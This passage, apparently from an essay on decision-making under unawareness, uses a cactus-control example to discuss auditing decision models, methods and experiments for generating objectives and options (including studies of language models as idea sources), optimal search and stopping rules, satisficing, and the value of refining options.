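The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. λ measures how much she trusts the models. If λ is very large, distributions outside her set are penalised too heavily to affect her choice, and she judges each option by the least favourable model in the set. If λ is small, she gives more weight to distributions under which the option turns out badly.

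In the original cactus table, suppose her only model gives the moth a 0.6 probability of eating the cactus. The status quo has a value of 40 for every λ, because its utility is the same in both states. Releasing the moth has a value of about 52.6 when λ is 50 and about 37.8 when λ is 20. The two options have equal value when λ is about 23, so she releases the moth only if her trust in the model, λ, is above that.

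This criterion makes her cautious about her probabilities without requiring her to say how they are wrong, but it still takes the options, states, outcomes and utilities as given. Lowering λ shifts probability towards the state in which the moth leaves the cactus alone, but it cannot add a state in which the moth eats native plants. Even if the table had one, relative entropy would keep its probability at zero if every model in her set gave it zero. The criterion also cannot recommend the chemical until somebody adds it to the options.

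### An audit of the cactus decision

The conservationist can check her table with four questions. The first two are mainly for finding missing options, the third is for finding missing states, and the last is for finding missing attributes.

| Question | Answer | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the question? | An agency that breeds the moths asked whether she wanted them | Ask how to clear the cactus safely; add the targeted chemical |
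| What does the table treat as fixed? | She must release the moth everywhere at once | Add a trial on an isolated site |
| Which outcome would embarrass the model? | The cactus disappears and the moth then destroys native plants | Add the pest state |
| Which value do the utilities omit? | Native plants | Score native plants in every outcome |

With the figures used earlier, including a utility of −200 for a pest, releasing the moth everywhere is worth 14.4, the status quo 40 and the chemical 75. The trial was worth 63.8 when uprooting was the conservationist's only fallback. Now that she knows of the chemical, she can spray if the trial goes badly. The trial lowers her final utility by 5, so she ends with 95 if the moth eats only the cactus and 70 otherwise. This plan is worth 0.48 × 95 + 0.52 × 70 = 82, more than any other option in the table. Her answers to two of the questions each supplied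 half of the plan, so she has to combine them before she recalculates.

Going back to the questions matters more than their order. For example, she may add native plants to her utilities and only then realise that the chemical could harm them too. She would then need to add another state and reconsider the figure of 75.

### Evidence and limits

The best evidence that criticism improves a decision comes from experiments with groups. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company. In some groups, half the members attacked the other half's recommendation or argued for a plan based on opposite assumptions. The remaining groups worked towards consensus. Judges gave higher ratings to the assumptions and recommendations of the groups that argued. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions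 more readily, which casts doubt on Phillips's idea that a model is good enough once unease has gone.

Studies of real organisations offer some support, but the evidence is weaker. Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony surveyed executives about 1,048 major business decisions and reported in 2010 that the quality of the decision process explained results about six times as well as the depth of the analysis. A good process included discussing uncertainties and hearing views that contradicted those of senior managers. However, the executives described their decisions afterwards, and people may remember a more open debate when things have gone well. Neither study tested a complete audit of options, states and values, and the case histories that Phillips reports have no comparison groups.

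A deeper objection is that an auditor can find only what she can imagine. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, regards identifying all the possible outcomes as the central difficulty of reasoning under great uncertainty. He distinguishes possibilities shown to be consistent with what people know from those they have ruled out. An auditor who lists the possibilities in neither group is less likely to treat "nobody has shown that this could happen" as "this cannot happen". But the list will still omit any possibility nobody has thought of, so Betz recommends that policymakers also expect surprises caused by serious gaps in their view of what is possible.

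Audits are still useful despite this objection, because an auditor may know things the modeller does not. An outsider who has worked with imported insects might think of native plants. But the objection does limit how much confidence a clean audit should give. Suppose the conservationist thinks her table has an even chance of containing a serious omission, and that an auditor would find such an omission 60 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If he finds nothing, the probability of an omission falls from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If a second, equally good auditor also finds nothing, it falls to about 0.14, provided that the two auditors miss omissions independently. If both learned about biological control from the same textbook and would miss the same things, the probability stays at 0.29.

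## Methods for finding more options

An audit can show that a table has too few options, but somebody still has to think of new ones. Keeney, in *Improving Your Decision-Making*, argues that people usually notice a problem, think of one or two solutions, and only then consider what they want. He recommends that they start with what they want, a method he calls value-focused thinking.

### Starting from what matters

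The first step is to state the decision broadly enough. Keeney gives the example of a person who asks whether to visit her grandmother next weekend. If she asks this every week, she may never go, so she should ask when to visit in the next four months. In *How to become your own decision architect and make better career decisions*, Siebert describes how he compared dozens of cars after his own broke down and bought one he came to regret. He had asked which car to buy instead of how to travel, so he never considered public transport or an electric bicycle. The conservationist made the same mistake when she asked only whether to release the moth.

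Next, she writes down everything she cares about in the decision, phrasing each item as an objective with a verb, such as "protect native plants". Keeney suggests that she imagine a perfect option and a terrible one, or ask what she might later regret.

She then separates ends from means by asking why she cares about each objective. Keeney applies this to a list of 23 objectives for somebody with cancer. He classifies nine as ends, including avoiding pain and an early death, and 14 as means, including having the best physicians. Only the ends should go into the utility function, to avoid double counting, but the means still help her find options.

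Finally, she asks how she could achieve her objectives, first one at a time, then in pairs and larger groups. She also tries to improve the options she already has.

| Objectives considered | Option suggested |
|---|---|
| Clear the cactus | Release the moth everywhere and spray whatever survives |
| Spend little | Clear a strip around the cactus to stop it spreading |
| Clear the cactus and protect native plants | Use a targeted chemical |
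| Find out what the moth eats (a means of protecting native plants) | Cage some moths with native plants before releasing any |

Keeney thinks using objectives to search for options is more helpful than the usual advice to think outside the box, because everything else in the world is outside the box and objectives narrow the search. In *Making Better Decision Makers* (2004), he guesses that of every 40 decisions that people think about systematically, about ten are settled by finding an option so good that the choice is obvious. Those decisions don't require calculating expected utilities.

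The method can miss options when the list of objectives is incomplete. If the conservationist forgets to list native plants, she has no reason to think of the cage.

### Remembering more objectives

Earlier experiments had shown that business students miss about half their objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for causes and remedies. They asked 94 students to list what mattered to them in choosing a poster, then showed them 36 possible objectives and asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49 per cent said they had thought too narrowly and 36 per cent said they had not thought enough.

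Data from the earlier experiments fitted both explanations. The researchers divided the possible objectives into four categories and, for each student, ranked the categories by how many objectives the student had listed in each. In one study, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. The researchers calculated that these averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if categories had made no difference. They probably overstated the effect, because ranking the categories after seeing the answers would produce some gap by chance.

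Category headings might help people think more broadly. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added 4.5 when they saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", though having a second chance to think may also have helped. In the next experiment, 158 students listed their objectives for choosing a business school in a single attempt. Those who saw headings listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those who did not. Both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed, so the headings seem to have made the lists more detailed but not more complete. Giving students four sample objectives did not help, and those students later recognised an average of 10.8 that they had missed.

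The third experiment directly tested giving people a second chance to list objectives. After 295 business students had listed an average of 6.4 objectives for a summer internship, the researchers asked them to add more. All but one group also read that people usually miss more than half of their important objectives and can find more with further thought.

| Request | Average number added | Students who added any |
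|---|---|---|
| Review the list, with no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Add any more, with the warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Add at least three, with the warning | 3.08 | 87% |
| Add at least six, with the warning | 3.90 | 94% |
| Add at least nine, with the warning | 4.87 | 87% |
| Add any more under four headings, with the warning | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made the largest difference, and higher targets produced longer lists. Students rated the added objectives almost as important as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28 out of 9), which suggests they were not just padding their lists to reach a target. Bond and colleagues recommend trying to double the first list, which is easy to apply because it requires no knowledge of the decision.

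### Using objectives to find options

Siebert and Keeney's *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015) reports five studies of important personal decisions. In the first, people identified fewer than half of their options, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they found. Siebert later put the share found at 40 per cent and said that people often missed the best option. If someone has found four of ten options, each equally likely to be the best, her list has a 40 per cent chance of including the best one. Finding three more raises that chance to 70 per cent.

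The other four studies tested ways of using objectives as prompts, and Siebert and Keeney conclude that prompting increased the number and quality of options. Keeney gives figures for business students thinking of ways to get more out of an internship, such as finding mentors and talking to previous interns. They thought of 5.5 options before listing their objectives. They added 3.9 when they used the objectives as prompts, and 5.7 when they concentrated on each objective separately.

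*The Effects of Elicitation Aids, Knowledge, and Problem Content on Option Quantity* (Butler and Scherer, 1997) compared ways of showing people objectives, using two workplace problems, one about sexual harassment and the other about pay. Each problem had two conflicting objectives. For the harassment problem, people listed more options when they saw the objectives one at a time than when they saw both together or neither. For the pay problem, they listed more high-quality options when they saw the objectives one at a time than when they saw neither.

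In a follow-up, *Effects of Solution Elicitation Aids and Need for Cognition*, Butler, Scherer and Reiter-Palmon (2003) gave 120 students the harassment problem, in which a lawyer has rejected her supervisor's advances and he now gives her worse assignments. She wants to end the harassment and stay on good terms with the firm. Students who saw these goals one at a time listed more solutions, more kinds of solution and more solutions that served both goals. Students who saw the goals together listed the fewest solutions that served one goal and neglected the other. Keeney's advice to consider objectives one at a time and then in pairs may therefore combine the advantages of both methods.

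However, the students who saw one goal at a time were also asked two times to give as many solutions as they could, while the others were asked once. Some of their advantage may have come from the second request, as in the dissertation experiment.

The prompts seemed to help most when people would otherwise have stopped early. Among students who were not shown goals, those who enjoyed demanding thought listed more kinds of solutions (a correlation of 0.52). This relationship was weak or absent among students who were shown goals.

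Studies differ on whether prompts help beginners as much as experts. In Siebert's 2016 study, *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, experience and prompting both improved the quality of options, and prompting helped people regardless of experience. He concludes that prompting can substitute for experience in some decisions. Butler and Scherer had earlier found that objectives helped experts more than novices to produce high-quality solutions. The studies used different problems, and the difference may depend on how much specialist knowledge each required. For example, asking how to protect native plants can remind people of a targeted chemical only if they have already heard of one.

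### Combining, relaxing and postponing

Other techniques start from the options already on the list. A strategy table breaks a plan into smaller choices and lists the alternatives for each in its own column. A complete plan consists of one entry from each column.

| First method | Where to start | If the first method fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uproot by hand | Everywhere | Uproot by hand |
| Release the moth | An isolated site | Release the moth |
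| Spray the chemical | | Spray the chemical |

These eight entries give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 plans. Six of them repeat a method that has just failed, which leaves 12. One of the 12, trying the moth on an isolated site and spraying if the trial goes badly, came out best in the audit, with an expected utility of 82.

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s and applied to jet engines, systematically examines the plans formed by taking one entry from each column of a table. Ten columns with four entries each give more than a million plans. Analysts can reduce the work by checking the 720 possible pairs of entries from different columns and discarding every plan that contains an incompatible pair. Users of strategy tables more often pick a few contrasting plans, such as the cheapest and the safest. Both methods can find new combinations of familiar elements,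 but not elements that nobody has entered.

Relaxing a constraint brings back the options it ruled out. Keeney advises people to ask why they set each constraint. If the conservationist drops the requirement to clear all the cactus, for example, she can consider containing it. She can also calculate how much utility she loses because of a constraint. Suppose a rule against spraying near streams excludes a plan with a utility of 90, and her best permitted plan has a utility of 82. Getting an exemption would be worthwhile if the effort lowered her utility by less than 8.

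Splitting an option into parts can produce a hybrid. For example, someone considering spraying a whole area with a chemical to clear cactus could instead uproot it by hand where it grows among native plants and spray the rest.

Trials and delays are additional options that provide information. A person chooses, learns something, and chooses again, a sequence Keeney calls linked decisions. Suppose the caged trial lowers the conservationist's final utility by 2. The trial shows whether the moth would become a pest, but not whether it would control the cactus in the field. If the moth would become a pest, which has a probability of 0.2, she sprays and ends with 73. Otherwise she releases the moth everywhere and sprays later if it fails, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 58 = 82. The whole plan has an expected utility of 0.2 × 73 + 0.8 × 82 = 80.2.

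This is slightly less than the 82 for the trial on an isolated site, but that figure holds only if the moths stay there. If they are pests and escape, she ends with −205 instead of 70. The caged trial is therefore better if the chance of escape is above about 3.3 per cent. She could also wait if a neighbouring district was about to release the same moth. If conditions there were similar, she would learn as much from its results as from her own trial on an isolated site, and waiting would be better if the loss from the delay was less than 5. If she would learn nothing by waiting, the delay would only give the cactus more time to spread.

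### Deciding to look

These techniques only help people who want another option. In *The Third Alternative*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky considers the argument that children should believe in Santa Claus because the belief gives them a sense of wonder. The argument compares the belief only with doing nothing, although watching a space shuttle launch might also inspire wonder. He says the first step towards a third option is deciding to look for one, and the last is deciding to accept it. He says most people fail at these steps rather than during the search.

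People may fail to find better options because they want to justify a policy they already prefer. An official who has just paid for a shipment of moths, for instance, may not welcome news of a better chemical. Yudkowsky suggests that people ask themselves whether they would be glad to discover a better option. He also recommends spending five minutes by a real clock looking for "wild and creative options", because otherwise people think for a moment and report that they found nothing.

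Yudkowsky offers no data, but the internship experiment gives him some support. Without the warning, 80 per cent of students added nothing when asked to review their lists, while most of those who read it found more objectives. But the students in Gettys's parking experiment missed most of the good ideas even when he paid for them. Unwillingness to search is therefore only part of the problem, and Yudkowsky accepts that some good options are hard to see.

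### Searching alone and in groups

Another person may know of an option that the chooser does not. The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised group brainstorming in the 1950s, with rules that encouraged people to produce many ideas and postpone criticism. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four with sets of four people who worked alone. The pooled lists of those who worked alone contained nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups produced.

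Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reported in 1987 that people brainstorming aloud in a group produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, mainly because they have to take turns speaking. While one person speaks, the others may forget their ideas or stop thinking of new ones. Groups can avoid this by having everyone write down ideas at the same time.

Bond and colleagues recommend that each member of a group list objectives alone and try to double the list before discussing it with the others. Keeney gives similar advice for options, because people can fixate on early suggestions. The experiments support working alone first, but the discussion is still useful because one person's idea may lead someone else to an idea that neither had listed.

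### Language models as a source of ideas

A language model can produce a list in seconds, and several recent studies have examined how good such lists are. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives in six settings, including evacuating large buildings and planning cybersecurity, for which experienced decision analysts had already published a set. They scored the model's lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and analysts who had published the original sets reviewed the scores.

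The individual objectives were mostly good, with median scores of 5 or higher for being measurable, understandable, usable in practice and within the decision maker's control. The lists as a whole were weaker, with medians between 2 and 3 for completeness, conciseness, avoiding redundancy and similar properties. Most lists contained 20 objectives, many of which were means to other objectives. The lists for evacuating a building still left out the risk to rescuers. Keeney, whose paper supplied the benchmark for that case, called both of the model's lists "better than most individuals could create" but unsuitable for evaluating options.

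Detailed instructions improved only 15 of the 54 scores and lowered six. In two settings, the researchers also gave the model Keeney's hints for finding objectives and an expert's criticism of its first answer. The new lists had only six objectives each and were much less redundant. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 in one setting but fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other, so the extra help mainly removed unnecessary objectives. Redundancy matters less when people use the list to think of options, since a means to an objective can also suggest options. GPT-4o Mini is old and small by current standards, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

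*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) collected compromises and reframed solutions from humans and GPT-5 and added them to moral dilemmas that had offered two choices. People chose one of the additions 60.4 per cent of the time when humans had written them and 62.2 per cent when GPT-5 had. For fifteen language models acting as judges, the figures were 41 per cent for the human additions and 82 per cent for GPT-5's. The human and GPT-5 additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not have caused the gap, but the result is still a reason for caution about using one model to rank another's ideas.

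Another possible problem is that one model's ideas resemble each other. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares the quality of product ideas from people and from AI, treating each idea as a random draw from a range of quality. It points out that success depends on the best idea, not the average, so a list of similar ideas may be worth less than its average quality suggests.

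Suppose human ideas vary independently in quality, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model's ideas average 0.3 with the same standard deviation, but they are so similar that their qualities have a correlation of 0.5. With three ideas from each source, the best model idea averages 0.90 and the best human idea 0.85. With ten from each, the best model idea averages 1.39 and the best human idea 1.54. The model is the better source for a short list, but its additional ideas help less because they tend to be good or bad together.

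An AI model may also give different users the same ideas. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT produced ideas rated more creative than those of people working without it. In a later analysis of the same data, the most extreme case was a toy-design task, where only 6 per cent of the ChatGPT ideas were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people working without it. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), help from a shared AI agent improved each person's work and saved effort, but the diversity of the whole group's work fell as more people used the agent. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that spreading users across models from different companies did not restore the lost diversity.

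The conservationist loses nothing if someone in another country receives the same good suggestion. But she may gain little from pooling ten colleagues' lists of ideas if they all consult the same model. Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm before consulting a model, so that they don't fixate on its suggestions, and then combine the lists.

In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more diverse after an AI model asked them questions. The model's suggestions made ideas less diverse in a task about unusual uses for objects, but ideas stayed highly diverse in a task about new products. A model that asks the conservationist what she wants to protect would be using Keeney's method, and her answers would depend on her own knowledge and values.

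### From longer lists to better choices

Researchers disagree about whether producing more ideas reliably leads to better ones. In the experiment about the lawyer, students who listed the most solutions also found the most effective ones, but some brainstorming experiments have found no relation between quantity and quality. Counting options also rewards trivial variations. Spraying 9, 10 or 11 litres per hectare counts as three options, but a ban on the chemical would remove all three. Adding the caged trial would give the conservationist a plan that could still work after a ban, if the moth proved safe. Longer lists also increase the optimizer's curse, so she should examine the apparent winner more carefully as her list grows.

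Most of these studies measured lists and ratings, not how decisions turned out. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify the best solution to a problem like the lawyer's, so they had two judges rate the solutions. The judges usually agreed, but both could have overrated a solution that would fail in a real law firm. With the moral dilemmas, researchers also measured choices and found that people often choose an added option, though the choices were hypothetical.

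Siebert cites research in which people who take the initiative in their decisions, partly by looking for better options, are more satisfied with their lives. Life satisfaction is closer to the outcome that matters than the number of ideas people produce, but initiative may not be the cause, since people who are already satisfied may find it easier to take the initiative. A stronger test would randomly assign people facing similar decisions to different methods of finding options and track how their decisions turned out.

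## When to stop searching and choose

The conservationist could spend years looking for better ways to clear cactus, and the cactus would spread in the meantime. Whether she should look for one more option depends on how much it is likely to improve on the best one she has. Suppose her best is the moth, with a utility of 68 in the original table, and she thinks the next method she finds is equally likely to have any utility from 0 to 100. The new method's expected utility is only 50, but she can ignore the method if it turns out worse than the moth. It has a 0.32 probability of being better, in which case it is better by 16 on average. Finding it is therefore worth 0.32 × 16 = 5.12.

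If her best option so far is worth *b* and the new one is worth *X*, the expected gain is the average of *X* − *b*, counting every case in which *X* falls short of *b* as zero:

gain = E[max(*X* − *b*, 0)] = (100 − *b*)² / 200.

The last expression holds for this example, where *X* is uniform between 0 and 100. The gain shrinks as her best option improves, and at *b* = 80 it is 2. If each search lowers her final utility by 2, she should keep searching until her best option is worth at least 80.

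She needs to look only one step ahead. Once she has an option worth 80, the expected gain from another search no longer exceeds its cost. She can always return to that option, so her best option can never get worse, and no later search would be worthwhile either. If she follows this rule and new options never run out, each search has a 0.2 chance of being her last. On average, she makes five searches, at a total cost of 10, and finishes with an option worth 90. The whole search is therefore worth 90 − 10 = 80, 12 more than the moth.

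The average quality of new options is a poor guide to whether they are worth finding. Suppose a laboratory is testing a fungus that has a 0.2 chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is only 20, but learning the result is worth 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 to someone who already has the moth, because a successful fungus would be worth 32 more than the moth.

### Sources of different kinds

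A searcher with several places to look also has to decide where to look first. Weitzman (1979) solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, using a model of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward that is independent of the rewards in the other boxes. The searcher knows how much each box costs to open and the probabilities of its possible rewards. She opens as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, and keeps only the best reward.

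Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, *z*. If opening a box causes no delay, this is the number that makes the expected gain equal to the cost:

cost = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)].

The searcher should next open the closed box with the highest reservation price. She should stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

Suppose the conservationist can pay 2 for the laboratory's result or 2 for an adviser's suggestion, which is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. The adviser's reservation price is 80, as before. The laboratory's is 90, because 0.2 × (100 − 90) = 2. She should therefore start with the laboratory and consult the adviser only if the fungus fails. This order has an expected value of 74.9, compared with 74.6 for the reverse. Starting with the laboratory gives her a one-in-five chance of avoiding the second fee, while starting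 with the adviser gives her a one-in-ten chance, since the suggestion would have to be worth more than 90.

In Weitzman's example, an organisation can research two technologies for the same purpose, and the interest rate is 10 per cent per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Duration | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
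| Value if it is the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |
| Value of the best plan that starts with it | 55.9 | 56.3 |

The organisation should research omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and saves more on average. If alpha saved only 55, omega would still be worth trying, but if omega saved 240, the search would end. A box's place in the order depends only on the rewards above its reservation price.

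*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a later interpretation by Kleinberg and colleagues. They cap each box's reward at its reservation price and then ignore the search costs. The average of the highest capped reward equals the value of the best search. For the conservationist, capping the fungus at 90 and the adviser's suggestion at 80 gives 74.9 again.

Weitzman acknowledges that the rule is less general than it looks. If the organisation could research only one technology, it should choose alpha. The rule also requires the searcher to open a box before taking what is inside. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this requirement and finds that both the search order and the stopping point can change. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to be worth 60 or 90, and a trial to find out which costs 10. The chemical's reservation price is 70,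 so under Weitzman's rule someone who already has the moth at 68 should run the trial. Running it has an expected value of 69 after its cost, while using the chemical without a trial has an expected value of 75.

Weitzman also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. In practice, someone who gets three poor suggestions from an adviser has reason to expect a poor fourth. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation prices still give the best policy for many of the ways a searcher might learn as she goes. However, she may not have thought of every source, and she can't calculate a reservation price for one she has missed.

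### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon doubted that people could carry out calculations like these. In the 1950s he proposed that they "satisfice", meaning that they set an aspiration level, examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

When all the options come from one source, Weitzman's rule has the same form. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 80 would make the choices that follow from the conservationist's calculation. If the satisficer only guesses at the level, the results depend on how far off the guess is.

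| Aspiration level | Average number of searches | Average utility of the option taken | Utility after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

If she guesses 70, she loses less than 2. Aiming too high is more dangerous than aiming too low, since a level of 95 leaves her worse off than releasing the moth at the start.

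Hammond finds satisficing hard to justify except as a compromise between the benefits of further search and its cost. He adds that someone who reaches her aspiration level quickly and easily should raise it. That is good advice if she can learn something from her quick success about the options still to come. If she already knows their range and finds an option worth 85 on her first attempt, she was lucky and should take that option.

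Hammond mainly proposes that people should satisfice when they choose a model and optimise within it. The conservationist may reasonably decide that a table of four methods is detailed enough. But if that table gives 82 for a trial of the moth and 75 for the chemical, the fact that 75 is good enough is no reason to pick the chemical. Hammond compares this with a procedure that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied, in which a person draws up a shortlist from an unmanageable number of options and then picks the best one.

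The proposal works well when filling in the table is hard and comparing the rows is easy, but it is less helpful when each row needs a season of field trials. Someone who stops after her second trial because the method is worth 80 has not passed over a better row, since the untested rows have no figures yet. Hammond could say that she has settled for a model with two rows, but then he and Simon would give the same advice.

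### Splitting the best option

She can also gain by describing her best option in more detail. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give conditions under which this has a strictly positive expected value. Suppose her best option is *A*, with utility U(*A*), and further thought would split it into two versions worth *u*₁ and *u*₂. Let *q* be the probability that she would have ended up with the first version if she had simply chosen *A*. The theorem has two main conditions:

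- U(*A*) = E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂], so her current valuation equals the one she expects to have after thinking.
- There is some chance that *u*₁ and *u*₂ differ.

It follows that E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] is greater than U(*A*), because the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average and is above it whenever the numbers differ and both have positive weight.

Suppose the conservationist has never considered when to release the moth. There is a one-half chance that the season makes no difference and a release is worth 68 either way. Otherwise a spring release is worth 80 and an autumn release 56, and without thinking about it she would be equally likely to choose either. Her current valuation of 68 is therefore correct on average. Thinking about the season has a one-half chance of raising the value of her best option by 12, so it is worth 6.

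The guarantee applies only to the option that currently ranks first. If she already knows of a chemical worth 75, the same thought about the moth is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If the better version of the moth were worth only 74, the thought would be worth nothing.

She must also be able to choose which version occurs. If she split the release into "followed by a wet year" and "followed by a dry year", with the same utilities, the release would still be worth 68, because she cannot choose the weather. Even a perfect forecast would not help if her only alternative were the status quo, because the worse version of the release, at 56, is still better than the status quo, at 40. Control can also be partial. If her supplier has a one-quarter chance of delivering a spring order in autumn, ordering for spring is worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 56 = 74, and thinking about the season is worth 3. London and Mohseni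 recognise that people can distinguish more states than they can control, but their proof lists both versions as options.

The theorem uses her later utilities to measure the gain, so those utilities need to be trustworthy. Suppose the season never matters and both versions are really worth 68, but after some hurried reading she values them at 80 and 56. Her average valuation is unchanged and both conditions hold, so the theorem still implies a gain, even though she has gained nothing. If her utility function omits native plants, the highest-scoring version may also harm them most.

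London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize", and that people should treat their utility functions as provisional. The theorem supports the two-stage claim better than the claim about utility functions, because the gain in the proof comes from having two options instead of one. It does not cover a person who learns that she values native plants but finds no new way to act.

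Splitting an option can sometimes remove the need to weigh one value against another. Suppose the moth clears more cactus than uprooting by hand but harms more native plants. Releasing it only in spring might turn out better than uprooting on both counts, and she could then choose it without deciding how much cleared cactus would make up for a lost native plant. London and Mohseni show that such a discovery has a positive probability if her expectations allow for it, but they give no general reason to think it likely.

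They illustrate a similar gain between two people with an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. Once the two realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, each can have everything they wanted instead of settling for half the orange. The general result for bargaining is less secure than the example because its proof assumes that adding possible deals never lowers either side's payoff under John Nash's bargaining solution, which is not always true.

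If thinking takes effort, London and Mohseni's stopping rule resembles the one for finding new options. Suppose successive distinctions have expected gains of 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and the effort of thinking each one through subtracts 2. She should make the first two, for a net gain of 4 + 1 = 5, and stop. This assumes that expected gains shrink at every step, but they can grow when one distinction is useful only as preparation for another. For example, learning that suppliers sell two species of moth may be worth nothing until she asks which of them eats native plants. If those steps are worth 0 and 10, the pair has a net value of 6, but someone who looks only one step ahead will never begin.

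London and Mohseni suggest that their model could also cover entirely new options by treating them as refinements of a catch-all option. The guarantee would then apply only if "something I have not thought of" already ranked first in her table.

### When a better option may never turn up

The rules so far assume that a search produces something. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study searches that may find nothing. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which each action brings a reward and may move the chooser to a new situation. They add an action, "explore", whose only possible effect is to reveal an action the chooser did not know about. The chance of a discovery depends on how many actions remain hidden and how often she has already explored.

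They ask whether she can learn to act near-optimally, meaning that, for any margin and any risk of failure above zero, she can eventually earn a long-run average reward within that margin of the best possible, with no more than that risk. The answer depends on D(1, *t*), the probability that she finds a hidden action on try *t* if exactly one remains and all her earlier tries have failed. If no single try is certain to succeed and the sum of these probabilities over all *t* is finite, no method can guarantee near-optimal results in every process that fits what she knows. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues give a method that can.

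Their example has a single situation and two actions, one of them hidden. The chance of finding it on try *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)², so it is 1/4 on the first try, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The probability that it is still hidden after *t* tries is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(*t* + 1)²) = (*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1)).

The probability that the decision maker has not found the hidden action is 0.75 after one try and about 0.67 after two, and it stays above one half after any finite number of tries. This is true even if she knows that the action exists and exactly how much it is worth. Even an endless search would have a one-half chance of missing it. So if the known action is worth 68 and the hidden one 84, no policy can have an expected long-run reward above 76.

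A chance that shrinks more slowly gives a very different result, as does one that stays constant.

| Chance of discovery on try *t* | Still hidden after 10 tries | Still hidden after 100 tries | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 0.545 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 0.00003 | 0 |

The chance of success stays constant when someone tests possibilities at random from a finite set she understands. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a robotic helicopter by trying combinations of its controls. The chance may rise, as when someone looking for the power button on a new phone has already pressed most of its surface. Halpern and colleagues expect it to fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, who grows more discouraged with each failure.

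In their method, the chooser stops exploring a situation once the discovery probabilities of her tries add up to ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is a limit on the number of situations and δ is the risk of failure she accepts. With one situation and a risk of 0.05, the target is about 4.4. She reaches it after 44 tries if the chance of discovery is always 0.1, and after 121 if it is 1/(*t* + 1) on try *t*. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, applied the framework to a humanoid robot learning to walk. Most of the robot's possible movements would make it fall over, but it discovered several gaits, including backward ones and some that looked nothing like human walking.

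These results concern long-run averages, in which the utility lost to a finite search eventually becomes negligible. The conservationist makes her decision once, so that loss matters. Suppose a hidden method would raise her utility from 68 to 84 and each search lowers it by 2. If each search has a 0.1 chance of finding the method, she would certainly find it in the end, but the expected gain per search is only 1.6, so she should not start. If the chance on search *t* is instead 1/(*t* + 1)², her first search has an expected gain of 4 and her second about 1.8. She should search once and then stop, even though she might never have found the method however long she searched.

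She may also be unsure whether a better method exists. Suppose she gives this a probability of 0.5, and each search would find the method with probability 0.1 if it exists. After ten failed searches, the probability that it exists has fallen to about 0.26, so her chance of success on the next search is about 0.026, down from 0.05 on the first. If each search costs 0.5, she should give up after eight failures.

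### Deciding how long to decide

All these calculations need a model of the search, with its own list of sources, probabilities and costs. That model may be incomplete too, and checking it takes time. She could build another model to decide how long to spend checking, but it would raise the same problem. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes this as a regress of higher-order decision problems, which appears when theorists try to include the limits of human thinking in a theory of rational choice.

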